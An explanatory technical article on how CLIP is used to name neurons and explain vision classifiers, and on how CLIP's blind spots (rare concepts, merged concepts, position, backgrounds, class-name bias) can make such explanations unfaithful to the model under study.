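# How faithfully CLIP-based methods explain the vision models they probe

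## How CLIP is used to explain other vision models

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a class, such as "goldfish" or "zebra". To get from the pixels to the class, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which come without labels. Interpretability research tries to label them so that a person can check whether the network recognises a zebra by its stripes or by the grass it stands on.

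Concept names used to come from human annotators. Network Dissection (2017) needed a dataset in which people had marked objects and textures pixel by pixel. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, needed only a set of example pictures for each concept (30 from an image search were sometimes enough), but someone still had to collect them. Many newer methods choose names using a second neural network, CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and which can score how well any phrase fits any image. A researcher types in a list of phrases and needs no annotators, but every explanation then depends on CLIP as well as the model under study.

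### How CLIP works

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Both turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length, so images and texts become points in one space, called the shared embedding. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To make the data broad, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

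CLIP learns to match images with their texts. For each batch of N images and their N texts, training compares every image with every text. Of these N² combinations, N are real pairs and the rest are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of real pairs point in similar directions and those of wrong pairs do not. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

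The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With I(x) for the vector of image x and T(t) for the vector of text t, the CLIP score is

s(x, t) = I(x) · T(t) / (‖I(x)‖ ‖T(t)‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For the i-th image in the batch, the training loss is

−log [ exp(a · s(xᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(a · s(xᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

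where a is a multiplier that CLIP learns along with everything else, with a ceiling of 100. The loss is small when the right text beats all the others in the batch by a clear margin. A second loss does the same for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Nothing here requires an image's vector to record everything in the picture. It only has to separate the right text from the wrong ones, so there is little pressure to encode details that captions seldom mention.

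Once trained, CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the classes. This is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and CLIP predicts the class whose text has the highest CLIP score with the image. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP did much worse on some specialised tasks, such as tumour detection.

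Two properties of these scores also affect explanations based on them. First, the scores depend on wording. The template "A photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging the vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. A bare word can also be ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Second, the scores are comparative, so some phrase on the list always ranks first, even if none of them describes the image well. With the multiplier at its ceiling, a score of 0.30 for one phrase against 0.27 for its only rival becomes a probability of about 95% against 5%.

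### The target model and what CLIP does for it

The target model is the vision model that the researcher wants to explain. Usually it is a classifier that learnt from images and class labels, without any text. Its vision encoder, f, turns an image x into a feature vector z = f(x), and its classification head, g, turns the features into one number per class, the class logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The head is often linear, in which case the logit of class c is just a weighted sum of the features, w_c · z + b_c. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. (In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, researchers usually count a whole channel as one neuron and average its activation over the picture.)

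Researchers put CLIP to four uses on such a model.

- Naming neurons. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, run a collection of probe images through both the target model and CLIP, and look for the phrase whose CLIP scores best match the pattern of a neuron's activations. That phrase becomes the neuron's name.
- Translating features. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fit an aligner, a simple map from the target model's features to CLIP's image embedding. The translated features then have a cosine with any phrase, just as CLIP's own image vectors do.
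- Supplying concept labels. A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each of many concepts and predicts the class from those scores alone, which ordinarily requires people to label the training images concept by concept. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, put CLIP scores in place of the human labels.
- Supplying directions. Through an aligner, a phrase also picks out a direction in the target model's feature space, and Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measure how much a small step along it changes a class logit. In steering, a researcher moves the features along a chosen direction, or scales chosen units, in order to change the output.

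Sometimes the target model is built on CLIP. It may be CLIP's image encoder with a new head, as in some experiments by Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, or CLIP doing zero-shot classification. The features of such a model already lie in CLIP's embedding space, so explaining it doesn't require a map between two spaces. This removes one source of error but not the others.

### True of the image, false of the model

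Suppose a classifier has learnt to predict "goldfish" from the glass, gravel and plants of an aquarium. Someone uses a CLIP-based method to explain why it predicted "goldfish" for a photograph of a goldfish in a tank. The method returns "orange scales" because that phrase has the highest CLIP score on its list for the photograph. The phrase describes the image correctly but doesn't explain the prediction. The classifier's goldfish logit would stay high for an empty aquarium and fall for a goldfish in a plain white bowl.

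The explanation here lacks model faithfulness, meaning it does not identify what drives the target model's output. It does have concept correctness, because the score labelled "orange scales" tracks orange scales and the fish has them. Some papers use "faithfulness" for both properties, which makes their claims hard to compare.

A direction can also affect a model's prediction but have the wrong label. Goldfish and aquariums appear together in many photographs, so a direction labelled "orange scales" may track aquariums instead. A step along it would then raise the goldfish logit even though the label is wrong. Concept bottleneck models are particularly exposed to this problem. Their final layer uses only the concept scores, so the scores do drive the prediction, but it is uncertain whether the score called "orange scales" measures orange scales.

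When CLIP is the target model, an explanation may be accurate about the model even if it doesn't match the image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a method that breaks a CLIP prediction down into concepts. For the class "sea", its top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of them visible in the picture. The explanation could still be accurate about CLIP if its vectors associate the sea with hammocks because seaside captions mention them. It could also be noise. For the class "Cardinal", a bird, the same method returned "a pack of dholes" (a kind of wild dog), which is hard to defend as an explanation.

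In research on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. "Orange scales" is an example of such an explanation, because it wouldn't make a user suspicious the way "a pack of dholes" would.

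### Why a good match with the image proves nothing about the model

A high CLIP score is not evidence that an explanation is right, because the score s(x, t) depends only on the photograph x and the phrase t, not on f or g. The phrase "orange scales" gets the same score whether the classifier relies on the scales or on the aquarium, so the score can't show which of them it relies on.

Translating the target model's features into CLIP's space helps somewhat because the score now depends on f, though it still doesn't depend on the head g. The features may well encode that the fish is orange while the head gives that information no weight. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) raise the same concern about probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's activations. The classifier may pick up a mere correlation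 that the network does not use.

The problem extends to how papers grade explanations. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that earlier work measured an explanation's quality by the cosine similarity between CLIP's text and image vectors, which mainly rewards descriptions of visible content. A method that chooses phrases by CLIP score should do well on such a test almost by construction.

Kim and colleagues showed that the evidence behind a prediction can vary even when the pictures' subjects stay the same. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out which ones relied on the words. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on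 the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained on less reliable captions relied more on the picture, although the description "long green vegetable" fits the cucumber equally well for all four.

When Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers heat maps showing which pixels mattered to these networks, the workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

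*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) opens with a photograph of a cat for which feature translation gives "cushions" and the paper's own method gives "whisker spots". Cats do lie on cushions, so a classifier could use cushions to recognise them, just as the goldfish classifier uses the aquarium. The evidence for "whisker spots" is that the method first picks out the neurons that contribute to the cat logit, not that the phrase sounds more sensible than "cushions".

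### Where CLIP can replace the target model's evidence with its own

CLIP can affect an explanation through the concept set, the map between CLIP's space and the target model's, and the scoring of images. All four uses need a concept set. Feature translation and text-derived directions also need a map when the target model is not CLIP. Neuron naming and bottleneck labels depend on CLIP's scores for individual images.

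An explanation can only use concepts from the concept set. If "aquarium" is missing from the list, no method that ranks the list can return it. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write the list by asking it for each class's important features and for the things most commonly seen around the class, so the list can include backgrounds. For their bird dataset, though, they asked only about important features, so few words would have been available to explain a classifier that recognised ducks by the water. Their method then deletes every concept that gets only low CLIP scores on the training images. This is meant to remove concepts that are absent from the data and so cannot be learnt from it, but it also removes concepts that are present but that CLIP fails to recognise.

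The result for one phrase can also depend on which other phrases are on the list. To test CLIP for harmful bias, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, had it classify 10,000 photographs of faces using labels that included crime-related and animal terms. CLIP put 29.5% of the people aged 10 to 19 into one of those categories. When the researchers added the label "child" and reran the test with the same photographs and model, that figure fell to 14.7%, while the figure for people in their thirties only fell from 13.9% to 13.4%. The choice of phrases can affect an explanation that ranks them by CLIP score in the same way, regardless of the target model.

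The map from a target model's feature space to CLIP's can lose information that the model uses and add concepts that the model did not detect. CLIP's embedding has fewer dimensions than the feature spaces of most models that Moayeri and colleagues studied, so a linear map into it must send some feature directions to zero. The target model's head may depend on those directions, but comparing the translated features with phrases cannot reveal them. The map can add concepts because researchers fit it by making translated features match CLIP's vectors for the same images as closely as possible. If goldfish nearly always appear in aquariums in those images, the map may predict the aquarium part of CLIP's vector from the target model's goldfish features. The translated features of a goldfish on a white background would then still lean towards "aquarium", although the target model had detected no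 water.

CLIP replaces the human annotator in scoring images. If it gives every picture of an aquarium a high score for "orange scales", a neuron that responds to aquariums may be named "orange scales", and a bottleneck trained on those scores will learn the same confusion. Adding more probe images does not help, because the mistake is systematic. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well, and they would not rely on it for a network that classifies astronomical images.

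## What CLIP's embedding represents poorly

Many of CLIP's mistakes can be predicted from its training captions and from how training compares them with images. If the embedding lacks a concept, no phrase for that concept picks out the images that show it. If it merges two concepts, images that differ only in those concepts get nearly the same scores. If it entangles a concept with things that usually appear alongside it, the concept's score rises when those things appear without it. The target model may have none of these defects, and a CLIP-based explanation then wrongly attributes them to it.

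### Missing: concepts that are rare in the training data

CLIP recognises common things much better than rare ones. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference for 4,029 concepts from the class names, captions and prompts of 27 benchmarks. They counted the image-caption pairs in CLIP's training data where a text search found the concept in the caption and a tagging model found it in the image. They did not use CLIP as the tagger because it did poorly on fine-grained classes. They then compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models, trained on four public datasets of between 3 million and 400 million pairs.

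Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each gain of a few points takes several times as many examples. One model trained on 3 million pairs reached 14% on concepts with 1 to 10 examples, 20% with 10 to 100, 33% with 100 to 1,000 and 44% with 1,000 to 10,000. The largest model, trained on 400 million pairs, reached 59%, 62%, 68% and 77% in the same ranges. It also reached 60% on concepts with a count of zero, most likely because the searches missed many examples. The paper describes its counts as noisy.

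The trend could arise merely because common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used models trained on a 200-million-image dataset from which the 50 million images most similar to the test images had been removed. Accuracy dropped, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts. Rare concepts may still be harder for reasons other than their rarity, since many are species or aircraft variants that look much like other species or variants.

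Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by counting only captions in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*. They asked a language model for synonyms of each concept, searched the captions for all of them, and used a second language model to remove false matches, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet is 60–80%, depending on the version, but it is below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake.

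OpenAI's cap of 20,000 image-text pairs per search phrase did not prevent this imbalance, because it only limited the common concepts and could not add photographs of concepts that are rare on the web. Parashar and colleagues examined statistics for MetaCLIP, a later model whose data follow the same recipe. The average phrase matched only about 1,200 pairs, and more than half of the phrases matched fewer than 50.

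Newer training data have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Udandarao and colleagues built a benchmark, "Let It Wag!", from 130,000 photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 models on it. The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) for five of them.

| Image encoder | Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
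| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's original data | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, full version | 79.2 | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 79.2 | 63.0 | 16.2 |
| SigLIP SO400M | WebLI | 83.4 | 67.3 | 16.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-DFN | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

ViT stands for vision transformer, an architecture that cuts the image into patches. In each model's name, the letter gives the model's size (B, L or H, from smallest to largest) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. The first three models have the same architecture and size, so the 18-point difference on rare concepts between OpenAI's version and the DataComp version comes from data and training. Replacing the 2021 encoder is therefore an easy improvement for someone who wants to explain a classifier with unusual classes. The comparison stops in 2024, before SigLIP 2, so we can't tell from it how much more the newest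 encoders have improved.

Suppose a reptile classifier trained on labelled photographs has a neuron that responds only to night snakes. CLIP's scores for "night snake" barely separate night snakes from other snakes, so the phrase matches the neuron's activations poorly even if the concept set includes it. The method will probably label the neuron with a more familiar phrase, such as "rattlesnake" or "desert sand". The researcher might then conclude that the classifier confuses two snakes or relies on the sand, when it is CLIP that can't recognise the animal.

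CLIP sometimes recognizes a concept better when the prompt uses a different name for it. In the captions of LAION, a public training dataset, Parashar and colleagues found "ATM" ten times as often as "cash machine", and CLIP's accuracy on the class improved when they used the more common name. Failure with one name is therefore not enough to conclude that a concept is missing from CLIP's embedding.

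### Merged: different images, nearly the same vector

CLIP can also miss differences that have ordinary names. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", pairs of images that CLIP places close together and DINO places far apart. DINO is a vision encoder trained on images alone, so captions don't influence which differences it encodes. The resulting MMVP dataset consists of questions about such images for chatbots that accept image input.

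Suppose CLIP gives almost the same embedding to two photographs of a dog, one facing left and the other facing right, but DINO, the target model, gives them very different feature vectors. A head trained on DINO's features can easily separate "facing left" from "facing right". A DINO neuron that fires only for the dog facing left should be named "facing left", but CLIP gives that phrase almost the same score on both photographs. A CLIP-based naming method would still return its best match, which might be "dog", or "beach" if the dogs facing left happened to be on beaches.

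Translating DINO's features into CLIP's space also loses the difference. A linear aligner, h(z) = Wz + b, is fitted to CLIP's vectors, which are nearly the same for x and x′. If the fitting images include many such pairs, W(z − z′) will end up close to zero. The two photographs then get the same explanation even though DINO's head puts them in different classes.

Directions taken from text have the same problem. For a text vector t, the corresponding direction in DINO's feature space is roughly Wᵀt. Its dot product with the difference between the photographs is t · W(z − z′), which is again about zero. A researcher could step along the direction for every phrase in the concept set without ever moving the features from "left" towards "right". The test would therefore show no effect of orientation, even on a classifier that depends only on orientation.

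This argument holds only if CLIP's vectors for the two images are very close. If their cosine is c, the two images' scores for a phrase can differ by up to √(2 − 2c). At c = 0.99 the limit is 0.14, far more than the gap of 0.03 that can decide a zero-shot classification. So some phrase may separate a CLIP-blind pair, if its vector points along the small difference between the image vectors.

A chatbot's wrong answer on MMVP doesn't prove that CLIP lost the relevant detail. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two such errors by LLaVA-NeXT, a chatbot that receives images through CLIP's encoder. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a few active units out of many, to see what the encoder had detected. In one picture, a gloved hand holds a cup, but the chatbot answered that the cup was on a surface. Units for knitted gloves were active,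 and the chatbot answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". In the other picture, an elderly person stands with a walker, but the chatbot answered "sitting". Units for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and switching them off changed the answer to "standing".

So in the first case the encoder's output contained the right cue but the language model didn't use it, while in the second the encoder's output was itself wrong. Two hand-picked examples can't show which problem is more common. Both examples also concern the vectors of individual image patches, whereas CLIP scores use a single vector for the whole image, which may have lost details that the patch vectors still contain.

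#### Quantity

CLIP seems to represent number poorly. In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the words for 25 numbers between 0 and 100 were to "fewer" and "more" in nine of OpenAI's original CLIP models. The similarities did not rise or fall steadily with the number, and "zero" was the closest to both words. The vectors for generated images with different numbers of randomly placed circles lay close together, and in most of the models their similarity to "fewer" and "more" stayed nearly flat as the number of circles changed. In the two largest vision transformers, the similarity did change with the number of circles, but in the same way for both words.

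This study is small, and its test is odd because a single picture of circles shows neither "fewer" nor "more". Scoring the pictures against "three circles" and "seven circles" would have been more direct. The study also doesn't show whether later encoders do better.

If CLIP does merge quantities, it will poorly explain a classifier that counts. For a model that tells two-spot ladybirds from seven-spot ladybirds by the number of spots, a CLIP-based method would give "black spots on red" as the explanation for both. That description is accurate but omits the spot count, which is the only thing the model's decision depends on.

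#### Position

An object's position in a picture affects whether CLIP's image vector represents it at all. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used photographs in which one object is on, under or beside a table or chair. CLIP had to choose between four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together (the right answer) and an unrelated distractor. Objects on the furniture are usually near the centre of the picture, while those under or beside it are usually off-centre.

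All 17 models tested did worse off-centre. Of those with reasonable accuracy at the centre, OpenAI's old ViT-L/14 had the smallest drop, from 94.2% to 76.7%. SigLIP at a resolution of 512 pixels fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. The ViT-B/32 of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, fell from 65.7% to 10.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it kept choosing the furniture-only option. Recent variants also did worse, with SuperCLIP's larger model, from 2025, falling from 60.9% to 11.8%.

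An object under a table may also be smaller or partly hidden, so Chew and colleagues ran a second test, pasting objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds in different cells of a grid. The two OpenCLIP models whose results they plotted were again less accurate when objects were away from the centre.

Researchers broke CLIP's image vector down into a weighted sum of concept vectors. For a picture with a dog in the middle and a table, the main concepts included "table", "desk", "dog" and "puppy". When the dog was at the edge, "dog" and "puppy" were no longer among the main concepts, and "woodworking" and "dining" appeared. The image patches still carried information about off-centre objects. The loss occurred when CLIP combined the patches into one vector, a step in which most of its attention went to the centre.

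An explanation based on that vector can wrongly suggest that the target model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier correctly finds a dog at the edge of a photograph and predicts "dog", but CLIP's best-matching phrases for the photograph are "table" and "dining". The classifier then appears to have inferred the dog from the dining room. This is the reverse of the goldfish problem, because the classifier used the object but the explanation names the surroundings.

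Drawing red boxes around detected objects raised the off-centre accuracy of one EVA-02 model, another member of the CLIP family, from 35.1% to 69.0%, but lowered that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by 10 points. The boxes also require an object detector, which would add a third model to the explanation.

#### Word order

Chew and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that CLIP treats a text much like a bag of words and often fails to connect an attribute to the right object. "A black bird with a red beak" and "a red bird with a black beak" contain the same words, so CLIP may give them similar scores on any photograph. An explanation of a target model that responds to red beaks could therefore return the second phrase. Single-word concept sets avoid this mistake, but they can't express which part of the bird is red.

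### Entangled: scores that follow the wrong thing

In the cases so far, CLIP's scores respond too little to the concept, but they can also respond strongly to something else. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for the second problem by identifying which internal features raise a CLIP score.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of CLIP's last transformer layer, which gave them 30,000 units. For an image and a class name, they estimated the contribution of unit j to the CLIP score y as

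R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

where a_j is the unit's activation. This approximates how far the score would fall if the unit were switched off. When they actually switched off the units with the highest estimates, the score fell faster than when they removed units in random order.

For every ImageNet class they recorded the normal contribution of each unit on pictures of that class. Then they took pictures of other classes that nevertheless got a high score for the class name, and flagged units whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. After checking the flagged units by hand, they had 232 failure cases:

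- 76 came from ambiguous words, such as "crane".
- 78 came from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image that fits one half of the name may get a high score.
- 21 came from writing in the image.
- 57 came from spurious visual correlations, in which the score follows something that often accompanies the class.

Dreyer and colleagues tested several CLIP models on these cases. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen image from some other group, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They computed a "spurious AUC" against the misleading images and a "valid AUC" against images of all other classes. A model can have a high valid AUC and a low spurious AUC because misleading images are a small part of the data. But an explanation of a neuron may depend on those images if they are the ones that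 activate it.

Larger models did better on both measures. All the models were versions of CLIP trained on newer public data, up to a ViT-H/14 trained on 5 billion filtered pairs, so the defects persist in models newer than OpenAI's originals. It is harder to tell how much size helps, because the largest model also had different training data. In addition, all the failure cases came from ViT-B/16, and testing on one model's worst errors tends to make the other models look better than they are.

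Better prompts helped with some of the problems. Using ImageNet's full class description instead of the short name raised the spurious AUC by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound nouns. Using the full description together with templates such as "an image of a" raised it by 0.117 for writing in images. Neither change improved it for spurious correlations (−0.005, with a standard error of 0.012). A clearer prompt can specify whether "crane" means the bird or the machine, but it doesn't stop a spuriously correlated image feature from contributing to the score.

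Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, without using its text encoder. These classifiers handled ambiguity and writing better than text prompts did, but handled spurious correlations worse. A trained classifier can therefore associate a class with its surroundings more strongly than CLIP does with text prompts, and an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet could well do so too.

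These faults can lead to false explanations of a target model that doesn't share them. ImageNet has separate classes for crane the bird and crane the machine, so a model trained on its labels can distinguish them. If one of its neurons responds only to the bird, "crane" is a poor match because CLIP also gives building sites a high score for that word, and the neuron may be labelled "heron" instead. Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. If a classifier that can't recognise words predicts "shop" for a shopfront with "pizza" written over the door, CLIP can give "pizza" as the explanation even though the image shows no food.

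#### Backgrounds

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) measured how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. Their method groups the patches of an image by similarity, blocks CLIP's attention to one group at a time and records how far the score falls. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most for the wrong prediction lie mainly outside the object.

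Background drove only 9.1% of the ImageNet errors made by CLIP's ViT-B/16, while confusions between similar classes, such as the chimpanzee and the siamang (a gibbon), made up 46.6%. The share of background-driven errors was also almost the same in the easy and hard sets of CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark of animal photographs, at 6.2% and 7.3%. These results weaken the benchmark's case that CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard set is evidence of background reliance.

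But error counts understate the problem for explanations, because CLIP can also reach a correct label from the background. In one of the paper's examples, it correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. This counts as accurate, but it can mislead neuron naming in the same way as an aquarium that scores high for "orange scales". A neuron that responds to running water, with or without a bird, may be named "water ouzel", which would wrongly suggest that the model has a bird detector.

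Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 backgrounds each. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell by 24 points on average, though some classes hardly suffered and others lost more than 50. The background-driven share of errors rose to 15.6%. Changing the size of the object in the frame made matters worse: across 18 models, the background then accounted for between 28% and 51% of errors. (Some of the loss in accuracy may be due to the editing, since the pictures are partly synthetic.)

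Later encoders are more accurate on these pictures but not reliably less dependent on the background. With new backgrounds, a large SigLIP 2 model got 63.3% right, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. However, 25.3% of the SigLIP 2 model's errors were background-driven. Those errors made up about 9% of all images, compared with 7% for the OpenAI model and under 6% for the ViT-H/14 trained on 5 billion filtered pairs.

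#### Class names and details

An explanation often needs details such as "red beak" or "striped wings", but CLIP responds much more strongly to the name of the class. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing only a class name with prompts containing only a language model's description of the class. Average accuracy was 78.24% with names and 24.31% with descriptions. When the prompts combined a name with a description and CLIP had to get both right, accuracy was 2.28%.

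These figures probably exaggerate the weakness. Many bird species have red beaks, so even a perfect observer could not always identify the species from the description. In the combined test, several descriptions may fit the same photograph, but only one counts as correct.

Xue and colleagues' comparison of scores is more informative. With CLIP scores multiplied by 100, replacing the right class name with a wrong one lowered the score by 5.91 on average over six datasets. Keeping the right name but using another class's description lowered it by only 0.23. On a dataset of flowers, the wrong descriptions even scored slightly higher than the right ones. Some of the borrowed descriptions may have been true here too, since two flowers can both have yellow petals, but it is hard to explain by that alone why the drop for a wrong name was about 25 times the drop for a wrong description.

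A target model might have a neuron that responds to red beaks in any species. CLIP's score for "red beak" changes little with the colour of the beak, but its score for "parrot" differs a lot between parrots and other birds. If many of the red beaks in the probe images belong to parrots, "parrot" may match the neuron better than "red beak", and the method would mislabel the neuron as a parrot detector. Longer phrases can cause the opposite error. "A parrot with a red beak" can get a high score from the word "parrot" alone, so the method may give that label to a neuron that responds to parrots in general.

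Xue and colleagues report that CLIP matches such details better when it receives random crops of the image rather than the whole image. A crop of the head contains less of the parrot's body, so the body affects the score less. However, cropping also gives CLIP and the target model different inputs, unless the target model receives the same crop.

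## Naming neurons with CLIP

CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method for naming neurons, uses only a neuron's activations from the target model. The rest of the evidence for a name comes from CLIP, so concepts that CLIP lacks, merges or entangles can distort the names.

### CLIP-Dissect step by step

The user supplies a target model, a set of probe images and a concept set. The images need no labels.

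1. CLIP encodes every image and every phrase. The method stores their CLIP scores in a matrix P, with one row per image and one column per phrase.
2. The target model processes the same images. For each neuron, the method records one activation per image, which gives an activation vector q.
3. A similarity function compares q with each column of P. The phrase with the most similar column becomes the neuron's name.

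The accuracy of the names depends heavily on the similarity function. Oikarinen and Weng compared four functions on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct name is known because the neuron stands for one ImageNet class. They used the 1,000 class names as the concept set and ImageNet photographs as the probe images. Cosine similarity between a neuron's activations on these images and CLIP's image-concept similarity scores found the right name for 15.9% of the neurons, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that don't activate the neuron. The best function, soft-WPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), found the right name for 95.0%.

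Soft-WPMI first turns the CLIP scores of an image x into probabilities over the phrases, as in zero-shot classification:

p(t | x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / Σᵤ exp(a · P(x, u)), with a = 10

It also needs π(x), the probability that x is one of the images that show the neuron's concept. Oikarinen and Weng set π by rank: 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falling evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and 0 for all others. The similarity of phrase t to the neuron is then

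sim(t, q) = Σₓ log[1 + π(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t), with λ = 1

An image with π = 0 contributes log 1 = 0, so it has no effect. An image with π close to 1 contributes roughly log p(t | x), which is very negative if the phrase fits the image badly. The last term corrects for phrases that fit everything. The method estimates p(t) by computing the product of the same bracketed terms for every neuron in the layer and averaging the results. A phrase like "photo" may fit the top images of all the neurons, so it has a high p(t) and loses most of its advantage. A neuron's name therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer.

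The formula makes the name depend on very few images. With 20,000 phrases and a = 10, a phrase that scores 0.1 above its typical rival still has a probability of only about 0.00014. When probabilities are this small, the first term is approximately a constant plus a sum of the p(t | x) weighted by π / (1 − π). The weight is 499 for the top image and 32 for the hundredth, and the top ten images account for about a third of the total weight. If a neuron fires strongly for huskies and half as strongly for wolves, images of wolves may not reach the top hundred, and the name will then leave wolves out.

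CLIP-Dissect named all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with more than 4 hours for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng checked its names for 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged 65.5% of them to be a good match.

### A worked example: husky or snow?

Plain correlation is easier to follow than soft-WPMI and shows the same problem. Suppose a neuron responds to snow, and the concept set contains only "husky" and "snow". The first four rows of the table are the original probe images, and the fifth is one the researcher adds later.

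| Probe image | Activation | Score for "husky" | Score for "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Another husky in snow | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Car in a street | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Added later: snow, no dog | 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

On the first four images, the activations have a correlation of 0.997 with the "husky" scores and 0.986 with the "snow" scores, so the method wrongly names the neuron "husky". It can't separate the two explanations because the probe images never show snow without a husky. CLIP made no mistake, since both phrases describe the two active images.

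Adding the fifth image is enough to decide between "husky" and "snow", because CLIP scores the two phrases differently on it. The neuron fires on this image although it shows no dog, and the correlation for "husky" drops to 0.64 while the correlation for "snow" stays at 0.98. If the neuron had responded to huskies, its activation on this image would have been 0, and the correlations would have been 0.997 for "husky" and 0.53 for "snow".

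More images don't help distinguish two phrases if CLIP gives both the same score on every image. For example, a neuron might respond to huskies but not to malamutes, a similar breed of sled dog, while CLIP's scores for "husky" and "malamute" are always identical. If two huskies score 0.30 and 0.29 for both phrases, and two malamutes do too, the neuron's activations of (1, 1, 0, 0) have a correlation of 0 with either phrase's scores. Adding two cats, with activation 0 and scores of 0.15 and 0.16, raises both correlations to 0.50. Any further image adds the same number to both phrases' columns of P, so the correlations stay equal. Soft-WPMI can't distinguish the phrases either, because it too uses a phrase only through its column of P.

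With real encoders, the two columns would differ slightly, and the name would depend on that difference even if it had nothing to do with the breeds. If only the huskies stand in snow, "snow" may score higher than both breed names. The researcher can fix that error by adding images of huskies on grass, but to correct "malamute" to "husky" they would need a different encoder or human labels.

### Choosing the probe images and the concept set

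The names given to neurons can depend on the probe images even when the method doesn't use CLIP. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied Network Dissection to one scene classifier with two sets of human-labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons named with both sets, 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some of these neurons may respond to several things, but the name from one dataset usually scored below Network Dissection's threshold on the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the target model's training data.

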